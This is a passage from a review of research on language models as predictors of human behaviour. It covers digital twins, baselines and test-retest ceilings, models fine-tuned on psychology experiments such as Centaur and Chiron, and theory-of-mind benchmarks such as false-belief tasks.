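- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed by 0.175 on average from those of a model with no information about the person, and by 0.252 from the person's own.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of a model with only demographic details, at an average distance of 0.132.
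- **Unequal accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views.
- **Slanted opinions.** Twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- **Too much knowledge and rationality.** Twins tended to give the correct or logical answer where people did not.

The first two comparisons probably make the twins look worse than they are. No twin can predict the noise in a person's real answers, and a twin shares the generic model's mistakes about the average answer to each item because both are versions of the same model. Even a twin that used its record well might therefore be closer to the generic model than to the person.

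There is more direct evidence that digital twins are too rational. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of twins correctly answered 54, compared with about 10 percent of people. About 45 percent of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that was less dangerous than the disease it prevented, but only 4 percent of twins did. This may depend on the model. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested newer models on the same 16 experiments. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the human results, while the other models reproduced between five and seven.

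### How much of the difference between people models predict

Ahn and colleagues applied their measure to four public datasets. The first two were Twin-2K-500 and the follow-up studies with the same participants. The third was SocSci210, which contains 210 social science experiments. Kolluri and colleagues had fine-tuned a model on 170 of these, and Ahn and colleagues used its predictions for the other 40. The fourth was the American National Election Studies, a political survey, with the GPT-3 predictions that Argyle and colleagues had made for their silicon samples.

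Each model was compared with an item-mean baseline, which predicts a person's answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question and uses no information about the person.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | Share of deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
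| Election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline beat the model in all four. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the baseline uses real answers to the question while the model has to guess the average. A model could do worse than the baseline and still be good at telling people apart, like the second model in the camping example. But the last column measures that ability more directly, and those scores are low too. In the follow-up studies, removing the model's errors about the averages raised its score only from 4.4 to 5.7 percent.

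Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using language models as stand-ins for people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported, as a baseline, how well each question's average answer would have predicted those answers.

The small amount of signal is real, however. To check this, the team randomly reassigned each participant's set of predictions in the follow-up studies to someone else in the same study. If the predictions contained nothing specific to the person, this would make no difference. In 10,000 reassignments, the predictions never explained more than 0.036 percent of the deviations, compared with 4.44 percent when matched to the right people.

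Is 5 percent low because the models are poor, or because people are unpredictable? The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 help to answer this. Two answers by the same person to the same question share that person's general tendency and stable response, but not the noise. If the noise on the two occasions is independent, the correlation between the two deviations is

r = (Var θ + Var γ) / (Var θ + Var γ + Var ε)

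Some of the differences between people's answers persist when the same people are asked again. This stable share sets a test-retest ceiling on prediction, since even a model that knew every stable fact about a person could explain only that share.

For 49 questions that people answered about four weeks apart, r was 0.612, so stable differences made up 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations and the rest was noise. The twins explained 5.3 percent of the variance, less than a tenth of the most they could have explained. Some of the stability may come from people remembering their earlier answers, but the twins would still have done poorly unless memory accounted for nearly all of it.

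Of the 61.2 percentage points that were stable, 54.8 came from people's responses to particular questions and only 6.4 from their general tendencies. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered only 58 percent of the question-specific part, because those answers also contained noise.

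### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

Giving a model more information about a person improves its predictions. In the follow-up studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10 percent of the deviations with no persona, 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with the full survey record. But the gain from the full record is small, and the record is about 128,000 characters long. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long worked about as well.

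Changing the model made little difference. On the follow-up studies, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models all explained less than GPT-4.1's best result of 4.44 percent. These models date from 2025, but Zhang and Ma found a similar pattern with newer open-weight models. Their accuracy on the Twin-2K-500 tasks ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, and most correlations across people were below 0.30.

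Fine-tuning on human answers made individual predictions worse in both of the direct comparisons by Ahn and colleagues. In the follow-up studies, it widened the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the question-specific signal that the model recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance in deviations. Extra variation helps to predict individuals only if it matches real differences between them. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4.1-mini reduced the signal from 5.67 to 0.52 points.

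Fine-tuned models can also do well on familiar questions without getting better at new ones. One version of the SocSci210 model explained 7.57 percent of the deviations in the studies used to train it, but only 0.73 percent in the studies left out of its training. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.77 percent in the left-out studies.

### Better results from more relevant information

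Results from the interview participants are much more encouraging. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They also added a baseline that the first version lacked, which was to always predict the most common answer. This was right 59.3 percent of the time, and twins given only demographic details did barely better, at 60.4 percent. Twins given the interview reached 69.4 percent, and those given both the interview and the person's other survey answers reached 72.8 percent. When retested, the participants repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. The best twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and that retest figure.

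Predictions of personality traits also improved. On a five-point scale, the best twins had an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.65 for predicting the sample average and 0.30 for the participants' own retest. These twins' answers matched their own person's 73 percent of the time and a generic simulation's 64 percent of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins had matched the generic simulation more often. The richer information roughly halved seven of eight measures of distortion.

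These scores are based on matching answers or average errors, so they can't be compared directly with the share of deviations explained. The transcripts remain private, but academic researchers can apply for the participants' survey answers and the twins' predictions, which should be enough to calculate that share. Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it.

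The good results probably owe more to the relevant information the twins had than to the newer model. With interviews alone, the original twins, which ran on the older GPT-4o, had already scored 68.85 percent on a slightly different set of questions. Park and colleagues estimate that an interview directly answers about one survey question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The other survey answers covered the same broad subjects as the questions the twins had to predict.

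The advantage disappeared where the information was less relevant. In the economic games, where people divided real money or decided whether to cooperate, none of the prompted twins predicted their choices better than the sample average did, even with both the interview and the survey. A two-hour interview in which someone describes themselves as generous may not reveal how much money they would give to a stranger.

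### Missing information or a failure to use it

A model may predict a person's answers poorly because the persona lacks the necessary information, or because the model fails to use information that is there. Collecting better data about people would address the first problem, and building a better model would address the second.

Several results suggest that the models lacked relevant information about the people they were predicting. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for particular policies, the model recovered question-specific signal equal to 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations, about a quarter of the stable signal available. On 29 questions unrelated to these, it recovered only 0.4 points, although people's answers were also fairly stable. The personas included political party and ideology, which help predict a person's policy views but are much less useful for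 predicting how that person will judge a gamble. In the election survey, the model's predictions explained 21 percent of the differences between people in ideology and 19 percent in party identification, but almost none in patriotism.

Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, so a political topic does not by itself make a person's answers easy to predict. Their studies asked about less standard matters, such as how people view someone who donates to both parties, and knowing a person's party may help little in predicting that. Relevant information also mattered in Zhang and Ma's work on personality. Twins given only the parts of a person's record most relevant to personality predicted personality answers nearly as well as twins given the full record, and better than twins given only demographics.

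But missing information can't be the whole explanation. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of many variables, to the records behind the personas. In Twin-2K-500, the regression explained 15.35 percent of the deviations, compared with 5.28 percent for the language model. In the follow-up studies, it explained 9.00 percent, compared with 4.44 percent. The records therefore contained at least two or three times as much useful information as the language model used.

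The regression had an advantage because it was trained on other participants' answers to the same question. It could pick up from them, for example, that anxious people are less keen on camping, whereas the language model had to infer any such connection from its general knowledge. The language model may have had the right facts about a person but failed to infer how they related to the question. Even the regression explained only a quarter of the stable differences in Twin-2K-500, so much of what makes people differ may be missing from the records, or recorded in a form that a weighted sum can't capture.

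An experiment could test whether the persona gives the model too little information or the model fails to use the information it has. Using questions that people answer twice, researchers would prompt the model once with the usual persona and once with the person's answers to closely related questions added. They would also fit a regression to the same material to measure how much information the added answers contain. If the added answers sharply improved both the model's and the regression's predictions, the original persona had lacked information. If they improved only the regression's predictions, the model was failing to use what it had.

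A further version would add the personas of a few hundred other participants and their answers to the question, giving the language model the same advantage as the regression. If the model then predicted as well as the regression, it had previously lacked information about how people's traits relate to their answers. If it still did worse, the problem would be how it uses the information in its prompt.

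## Predicting choices with models trained on human behaviour

The regression that beat digital twins was trained on other people's recorded answers, and researchers can fine-tune language models on the same kind of data. They have mostly tried this with data from psychology experiments, which show what people did on every trial, including the inconsistent and mistaken choices that people seldom write about.

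### Predicting that people are rational

Models trained only on text have tended to predict that people are more rational than they are. The standard test uses risky choices, in which each option is a set of amounts with probabilities attached. The rational rule is to take the option with the higher expected value:

expected value = Σ (probability × amount)

By this rule, Ruth should toss the coin rather than take the sure $50. People depart from the rule in regular ways. They usually prefer a sure gain to a larger one that is only likely, but they buy lottery tickets. With losses they do the opposite: they gamble to escape a likely loss and buy insurance against an unlikely one.

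In 2024, five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, were tested on 9,831 pairs of gambles from choices13k, a dataset that records what share of people chose each option. The prompt described the two gambles and asked which one a human participant would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices.

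Reasoning made the predictions much more rational but hardly more accurate. For GPT-4 Turbo, it raised the correlation with the rational rule from 0.41 to 0.93, but the correlation with people's real choices only from 0.60 to 0.64. One possible cause is that editors remove bad arguments from published text, so models learn from writing that is more logical than the way its writers think. Another is that after working out both expected values in its answer, a model is likely to base its prediction on them.

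People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second test, models compared 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, such as a sweet. Giving up several other sweets to get it, for example, suggests a strong liking. GPT-4o's ranking had a 0.95 correlation with the ranking expected if the chooser is rational, and human judges rank the choices in nearly the same way. A model can therefore interpret choices as people do but still mispredict which choices people make.

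Newer models' own choices between gambles are very rational. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gambled on 99.2 percent of trials when the gamble had a higher expected value than the sure option, and on 2.6 percent when it had a lower one. The older GPT-4o-mini gambled on 82.9 and 53.6 percent of these trials, respectively. When the two options had the same expected value, GPT-5.2 gambled only 27.8 percent of the time, so it still leaned towards the sure option. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading reasoning models came close to maximising expected value, whereas GPT-4.1, a conversational model, chose almost at random between losses, as people did. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, though they often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs.

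These results are about what models choose, not what they predict people will choose. Digital twins come closer to testing predictions, because their prompts ask for a particular person's answers. Newer twins' mixed results on the classic experiments suggest that the bias has weakened in some models but not disappeared.

### Ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, on human choices. They first built a dataset, Psych-101, by rewriting the records of 160 psychology experiments as ordinary text. It covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include memory tests, gambles and many "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options such as slot machines and learn which pays best.

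Each document contains one participant's whole session. In one experiment, people decided which trees to plant in two gardens. The document begins with the instructions. Then, for each tree in turn, it describes the tree and gives the key the person pressed, the points they earned and the points the other key would have earned.

In the second step, Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15 percent of the originals. The loss was the same as in pretraining, except that it counted only the tokens recording a person's response, not the instructions or the points. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

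The test score is the same loss, also called the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the choices people made, so lower is better. The model sees the instructions and all earlier trials before it predicts each choice. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 percent. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for a collection of cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists designed for particular kinds of task. At these scores, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

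Predicting the choices of new people in a familiar experiment is a fairly easy test, so the team also altered the experiments. In a common version of the "two-step task", a participant chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then chooses an alien there who may hand over treasure. Psych-101 contains this version but not one that replaces the spaceships with magic carpets. On the magic-carpet version, Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and a cognitive model 0.61.

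Another test added a third option to a bandit task that had two options in the training data. Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the cognitive model 0.98, though Psych-101 included other bandit tasks with more than three options. The hardest test used logic problems based on the American law school admission test. Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning, but Centaur still beat Llama, scoring 1.65 to Llama's 1.92. Centaur also beat Llama on six other kinds of experiment absent from its training data, though one of the differences was small enough to be chance.

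The most discussed test of Centaur was based on a study in which volunteers watched players in four economic games and predicted their moves. The volunteers learned to predict human players but struggled with artificial players whose moves had matching statistics. Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the same task, and it predicted human players with 64 percent accuracy and artificial ones with 35 percent. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have learned something important about human cognition.

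The result shows that Centaur fails where people fail, which we would not expect of a general-purpose pattern finder. Centaur might represent motives such as greed, or it might only have learned which sequences of moves are common among people.

### How much comes from a person's earlier choices

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on information about the task. They made three altered versions of each of the four tasks on which it predicted people best. One removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Another removed everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed. The third replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

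Centaur's predictions got worse in all three versions, so it did use the missing text. But it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions or with the false ones, and on two tasks when given only the sequence of key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The false instructions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Centaur is trained to predict what the participant did, and the rest of the text shows that the participant isn't pressing J every time, so a good predictor should take that into account. The bare key presses are stronger evidence because they include no description of the task. People repeat themselves, alternate and fall into habits, and Centaur has evidently learned to use these patterns.

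An analysis by Binz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For two experiments, one of them choices13k, they estimated a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach if a person's choice depended only on chance and the options in front of them. Centaur beat the ceiling, which it could do only because a person's earlier choices help to predict the next one. When it had to predict each choice without the earlier ones, it scored about half of the ceiling, no better than the specialised cognitive models. On these gambles, then, training on behaviour brought a language model level with the cognitive models, and the rest of its advantage came from seeing the person's earlier choices.

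The comparison also favoured Centaur because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could adapt to each participant by reading their session so far. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to each participant.

None of this makes Centaur's predictions less accurate. A person's habits are legitimate evidence of which key they will press next. The objection matters when predicting the results of an experiment that nobody has run yet, because there are no earlier choices to use.

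### Producing a whole session

Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people. To do this, Centaur has to generate a whole session, and each choice it makes becomes part of the text it uses to make the next. Errors can then build up without the likelihood score detecting them.

Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, when the first machine stops paying. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But a simulation that follows this rule never switches from its first machine, however much it loses.

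Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on three tasks, having it both predict the next choice and generate whole sessions of its own. In the first task, one option paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 trials the two swapped. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, but when it generated its own sessions, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some sessions it never switched. Llama's sessions looked more realistic. The comparison data came from a standard formula for learning from reward, not from people, but people do normally switch within several trials of such a swap.

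The second task was the "horizon task", which compares how people choose when they have one choice left and when they have six. People explore more with six left, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur's simulated sessions didn't reproduce this difference, or the way people's choices improve as the trials run out. In Binz and colleagues' earlier simulations of the same task, however, Centaur seemed to explore in a similar way to people, and its average score was 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people.

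Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and a fitted parameter for exploration, while Namazova and colleagues counted how often the better option was chosen at each point in the session. The trial-by-trial comparison is more demanding, because different patterns of choices can produce similar totals. Even so, the two teams still disagree about exploration itself.

The third task was outside Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by a rule they must work out from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur was worse than people at dropping old rules and at keeping correct ones. A specialised model was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at generating realistic ones.

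These objections apply to Centaur as a predictor, despite its good likelihood scores. A researcher who used it to pilot a card-sorting experiment would get misleading results.

### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Suppose a model is given a record of Ruth turning down 20 gambles and predicts that she will turn down the next. The prediction will probably be right, but it doesn't explain her choice. An explanation would identify what she is responding to, for example that she is $50 short on the rent, and would imply that she might choose differently once the rent is paid. The model can't learn this from her choices unless the record covers a change in her circumstances.

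The NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* presents Centaur as a model that both explains and predicts human behaviour. Many cognitive scientists dispute that it explains behaviour. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur has not been severely tested on the effects that matter most to psychological theory. They also report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment, because it has none of the basic limits of human cognition. They add that even if Centaur behaved exactly like a human, it would be unclear what anyone had learned about the mind.

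Only the last of these is purely about explanation. Human limits often determine what people do, so a model without them will also make bad predictions in experiments that push people to those limits.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of memory rules some results out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, for example, but Centaur could learn to predict such results if its training data contained them. Its success with real human data therefore doesn't explain why human memory works as it does. Orr and colleagues also note that nobody has given the text versions of the experiments to human participants. People originally did many of these tasks with pictures and time limits, so Centaur and the people it was compared with were not always doing the same thing.

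Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make the argument with an experiment in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They gave five general-purpose language models information about how rewards work in the two-step task, without fine-tuning them on Psych-101. The models predicted 300 human decisions about as well as Centaur did in its published results on the task. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking for each decision 150 times. But if models with such different training score about the same, the score can't show which of them, if any, reaches its answer the way a person does.

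Binz and colleagues claim less for Centaur than some of the publicity does. An early version of their paper described Centaur as the first unified model of human cognition, but Orr and colleagues note that the published version weakened this claim. The published version describes turning Centaur into a theory as the next step for research.

It also includes an example of how Centaur could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had recommended them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, read the records and proposed that people choose the product with more recommendations and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The team turned this strategy into a formula, which predicted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. They looked at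 the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer recommendations because a more reliable expert favoured it.

The team changed the formula to assume that people weigh the number of recommendations against the reliability of the experts. This improved its fit score from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), about level with Centaur's 72.5. The final formula is the explanation, and a psychologist can read and test it. Centaur was useful for showing that the first formula had missed something predictable, which did not require anyone to know how Centaur worked. This seems a good answer to the objection that a model without a theory is useless to theorists, but it means accepting that Centaur is not itself a theory.

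### Following one person from task to task

Psych-101 doesn't link the records of people who took part in more than one experiment. A model trained on it can learn how people generally behave and adapt to someone during a session, but the data don't show whether a person who takes risks in one task also takes them in another.

In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data that does show this. Each of their 601 American participants did up to six of 12 tasks, which covered learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, judging categories and quantities, and sharing money with others. The resulting model, Cross-Centaur, predicts a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. It has 8 billion weights, far fewer than the original Centaur, and Asano and colleagues compared it with a Centaur of the same size that they had trained only on Psych-101.

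They held out about 20 percent of the participants for testing. Cross-Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the small Centaur did, but it had also trained on the tasks, so this alone doesn't show that it had learned anything about individuals. In a better test, they gave it a different person's choices in the first task. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of people's choices in the second task (lower is better).

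| Type of second task | With the same person's choices in the first task | With someone else's choices | With no first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risks and delays | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Categories and quantities | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Sharing and cooperation | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

Giving the model a person's own choices from the first task, rather than someone else's, improved its predictions in every type of task. The probability that the model gave to the person's next choice rose by about 7 percent in relative terms for tasks involving risks and delays, and by under 1 percent for tasks involving categories and quantities. These gains are small partly because the model also receives the person's earlier choices in the second task, which already reveal a good deal.

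In a separate test, Asano and colleagues left whole tasks out of training. Cross-Centaur then beat the small Centaur on nine of the 12 tasks, usually by very little, and lost on three, including a simple choice between gambles. It had learned something about how a person's behaviour in one familiar task relates to their behaviour in another, but little that applied to a new kind of task.

### Training on questionnaires and experiments

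Other researchers have fine-tuned models on social science studies, in which people mostly answer questions rather than repeat a task many times. Fine-tuning on SocSci210, a dataset of such studies, brought the overall spread of answers closer to that of humans, but captured almost nothing about individuals in the 40 experiments held out from training.

Chiron, from November 2026, is the most ambitious of these models so far. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on three tasks at once: estimating a person's psychological traits from their writing or answers, predicting their other answers, and simulating the participants in an experiment. The training and test data contain 288,307 records of people and about 1.4 million answers or choices, though some of the records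 are synthetic.

To predict individuals, Chiron reads some of a person's answers or writing and then answers multiple-choice questions about that person. Across 29 kinds of questionnaire and text, it was right 50.4 percent of the time on average. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, given the same information, were right 39.3 to 41.8 percent of the time.

Most of this advantage comes from material similar to what Chiron saw in training. Chiron had trained on other people's records for 25 of the 29 kinds, and on those it scored 52.2 percent against 42.5 percent for the best competitor. On the four questionnaires that Ye and colleagues left out of this part of the training, it scored 39.1 percent against 37.0 percent. The competitors had no special training on any of the questionnaires, so part of Chiron's larger lead may come from knowing the typical answer to each question.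 Subtracting each question's average answer, as Ahn and colleagues did for digital twins, would show how much of the lead reflects knowledge of the individual.

Chiron's estimates of traits such as anxiety and extraversion had an average correlation of 0.390 with people's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.320 to 0.353 for the other models. This is a real improvement, but a correlation of 0.390 still explains only about 15 percent of the differences between people. An added component calculates Chiron's estimates from the model's activations, instead of the model writing them as text, which probably helps explain why they vary more from person to person than the ratings that chatbots write. On five personality traits, they still vary only 57 percent as much as people's own scores.

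The gains were largest for simulated experiments. Published studies rarely include each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues built artificial participants for training. They took answers from other language models and edited them until their averages, spread and treatment effects matched the published human results. They trained on 63 experiments and held out 15.

Chiron's average error on 25 effect sizes from the held-out experiments was 0.224. The three frontier models' errors ranged from 1.254 to 3.895, largely because their simulated participants gave nearly identical answers, which inflates effect sizes. The Qwen model before fine-tuning also did better than the frontier models, with an error of 0.798. Chiron got the direction of the effect right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with at most 83.3 percent for the others.

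An error of 0.224 is still about as large as many real effects in social science, and it affects what researchers can conclude. Ye and colleagues checked 53 statistical tests from the held-out experiments. Chiron correctly found no significant effect in 14 of them, compared with two to five for the other models. But it detected only 20 of the effects that were significant in people, while the others detected 29 to 31. Overall, Chiron classified 34 tests correctly, about as many as the models it was meant to improve on.

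## Working out what other people believe

Centaur and Chiron predict people's behaviour from records of their past choices or answers. But what people do also depends on what they believe about their situation, and they may be wrong about it, as Linda was about David's reference letter. To predict what they do, a model has to keep what they believe separate from what actually happened.

Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge, to oneself and others. Most tests of theory of mind in language models concern beliefs, because a story can specify exactly what each character has seen and heard.

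### The false-belief task

The standard test is the false-belief task. In its best-known version, a girl called Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, another girl, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back, and the right answer is the basket. Children under about four and a half tend to say the box, where the marble really is (Getachew and Saparov, 2025, *Language Models Might Not Understand You*).

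Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, describe the reasoning behind the right answer as a loop. At each step t, a person observes some part of the world, Oₜ. This updates the person's beliefs, B, and those beliefs combine with the person's goal, G, to produce an action, A:

Bₜ = Γ(Bₜ₋₁, Oₜ)

Aₜ = π(G, Bₜ)

Γ is the rule for updating beliefs and π is the rule for choosing actions. The true state of the world appears in neither formula, because it affects Sally only through what she observes. She observes nothing while she is out of the room, so she still believes the marble is in the basket. Her goal is to get it back, so she looks there.

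The test only works if Sally's belief is false. If she had watched Anne move the marble to the box, she would know it was there, and a model that ignored Sally and just reported the marble's location would pass.

A model can pass a theory of mind test without working out what the character believes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites the criterion that, in a good test, no process simpler than theory of mind could explain success. The Sally and Anne story fails this criterion for language models because it is so famous that a model may have memorised the answer, or learned the crude rule that characters in such stories look where the object is not.

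### Small changes to familiar stories

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93 percent of a set of false-belief tasks. Li and colleagues describe this as the level of a nine-year-old. Kosinski argued that we must either accept that such models have theory of mind or rethink the tests we use on people.

Within weeks, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details of Kosinski's stories. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label. Ullman's changes gave her a reason to doubt it, but GPT-3.5's answers hardly changed.

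| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to Sam believing "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None (chocolate is correct) | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99 percent, although Mark had moved the cat himself. GPT-3.5 very much appears to have followed the crude rule here.

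Ullman argues that a few such failures should count for more than many passes. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, and an average score of 99 percent would hide this. Ullman also rejects Kosinski's claim that we must either credit the machine with the ability or discard the test. We can trust a test for people and still doubt a machine that passes it, because we also consider how each is likely to arrive at its answers.

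Later studies produced better results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version of Kosinski's work published in 2024, for which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. Also in 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wide range of tests. It matched them on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony and other non-literal language.

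### Stories built to fool a model

Any fixed set of test stories may end up in the training text of later models. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a program to generate new stories. The program builds each story from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. After each action, it updates a record of what every character knows. It can also add a secret observer, or a character who misses an event because they are distracted by a phone. The correct answers come from the record, so no language model has to supply them.

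The program also searches for difficult stories. It tests the model being evaluated with questions about each unfinished story, then tends to continue the stories that the model got wrong. Sclar and colleagues did this with 18 combinations of actions and scored only first-order questions, which are about what one character believes about the world. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as low as 9 percent and Llama-3.1-70B's as low as 0 percent.

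These two figures are each model's worst result out of 18, on stories chosen because that same model had trouble with them. On their best combinations, GPT-4o scored 77 percent and Llama 75 percent. There are therefore simple stories on which these models fail almost completely, but the low scores don't measure how often the models fail on ordinary stories. Sclar and colleagues also found that the models had trouble keeping track of plain facts, such as where an object was, so some of the errors had little to do with beliefs.

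### Newer models on new stories

De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations and gave them to four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. The models answered nearly all the standard Sally and Anne questions correctly and now passed most of the altered stories too, including the one with the transparent container and the misleading label.

The models still did badly on two alterations. In one, someone moves an object between two transparent containers while its owner is away. In the other, the object sits on top of the containers instead of inside them. In both cases, the owner should see where the object is on coming back. GPT-5 earned half marks on the first alteration, and every other score on the two was zero. Claude called one of these stories a classic false-belief task and gave the standard answer to that task. Each alteration had only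 two questions, and the seriousness of the error may be debatable, since someone who walks into a room might glance at the old place first.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, traced many failures on tasks with transparent containers to models not making the common-sense inference that someone who sees such a container knows what is in it. If so, a model may handle beliefs correctly once it knows what a character has noticed. But in real life, working out what people believe mostly requires working out what they notice, so a model that can't do this will still mispredict them.

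Getachew and Saparov tested how much the familiar plot helps models. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100 percent on the Sally and Anne story. The researchers also used randomly generated stories of the same length, in which characters move between rooms and the model is asked where one character thinks another is. GPT-4 scored 75 percent on these and R1 scored 87 percent. Twelve students averaged 96 percent on stories of this kind.

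They also separated reasoning about beliefs from keeping track of events. For stories of 100 events, they asked second-order questions, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. They then asked control questions that had the same answers but didn't mention beliefs, such as where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models all did far worse on the belief questions. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 9 points on these, despite being about two years apart. However, the control questions specify which moment in the story to look for, so they remove some of the searching as well as the reasoning about beliefs.

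GPT-5.4 also had uneven scores on older benchmarks. Qian and colleagues found that, when asked directly, it averaged 72.6 percent across five of them, with scores ranging from 48.7 percent on questions about the beliefs and goals of people at home to 86.9 percent on short stories about beliefs and actions. They then had models use a scaffold, a program that keeps a separate record of each character's observations and beliefs and updates it by the loop described above. Claude Opus averaged 95.9 percent this way. The much smaller Qwen3-14B rose from 45.9 to 95.0 percent, so most of the errors seem to come from losing track of who knows what. However, the scaffold's rules already state that people learn only from what they can observe, which is the principle the tests are meant to measure.

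None of these studies tested the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5, so how the newest systems would do is an open question.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

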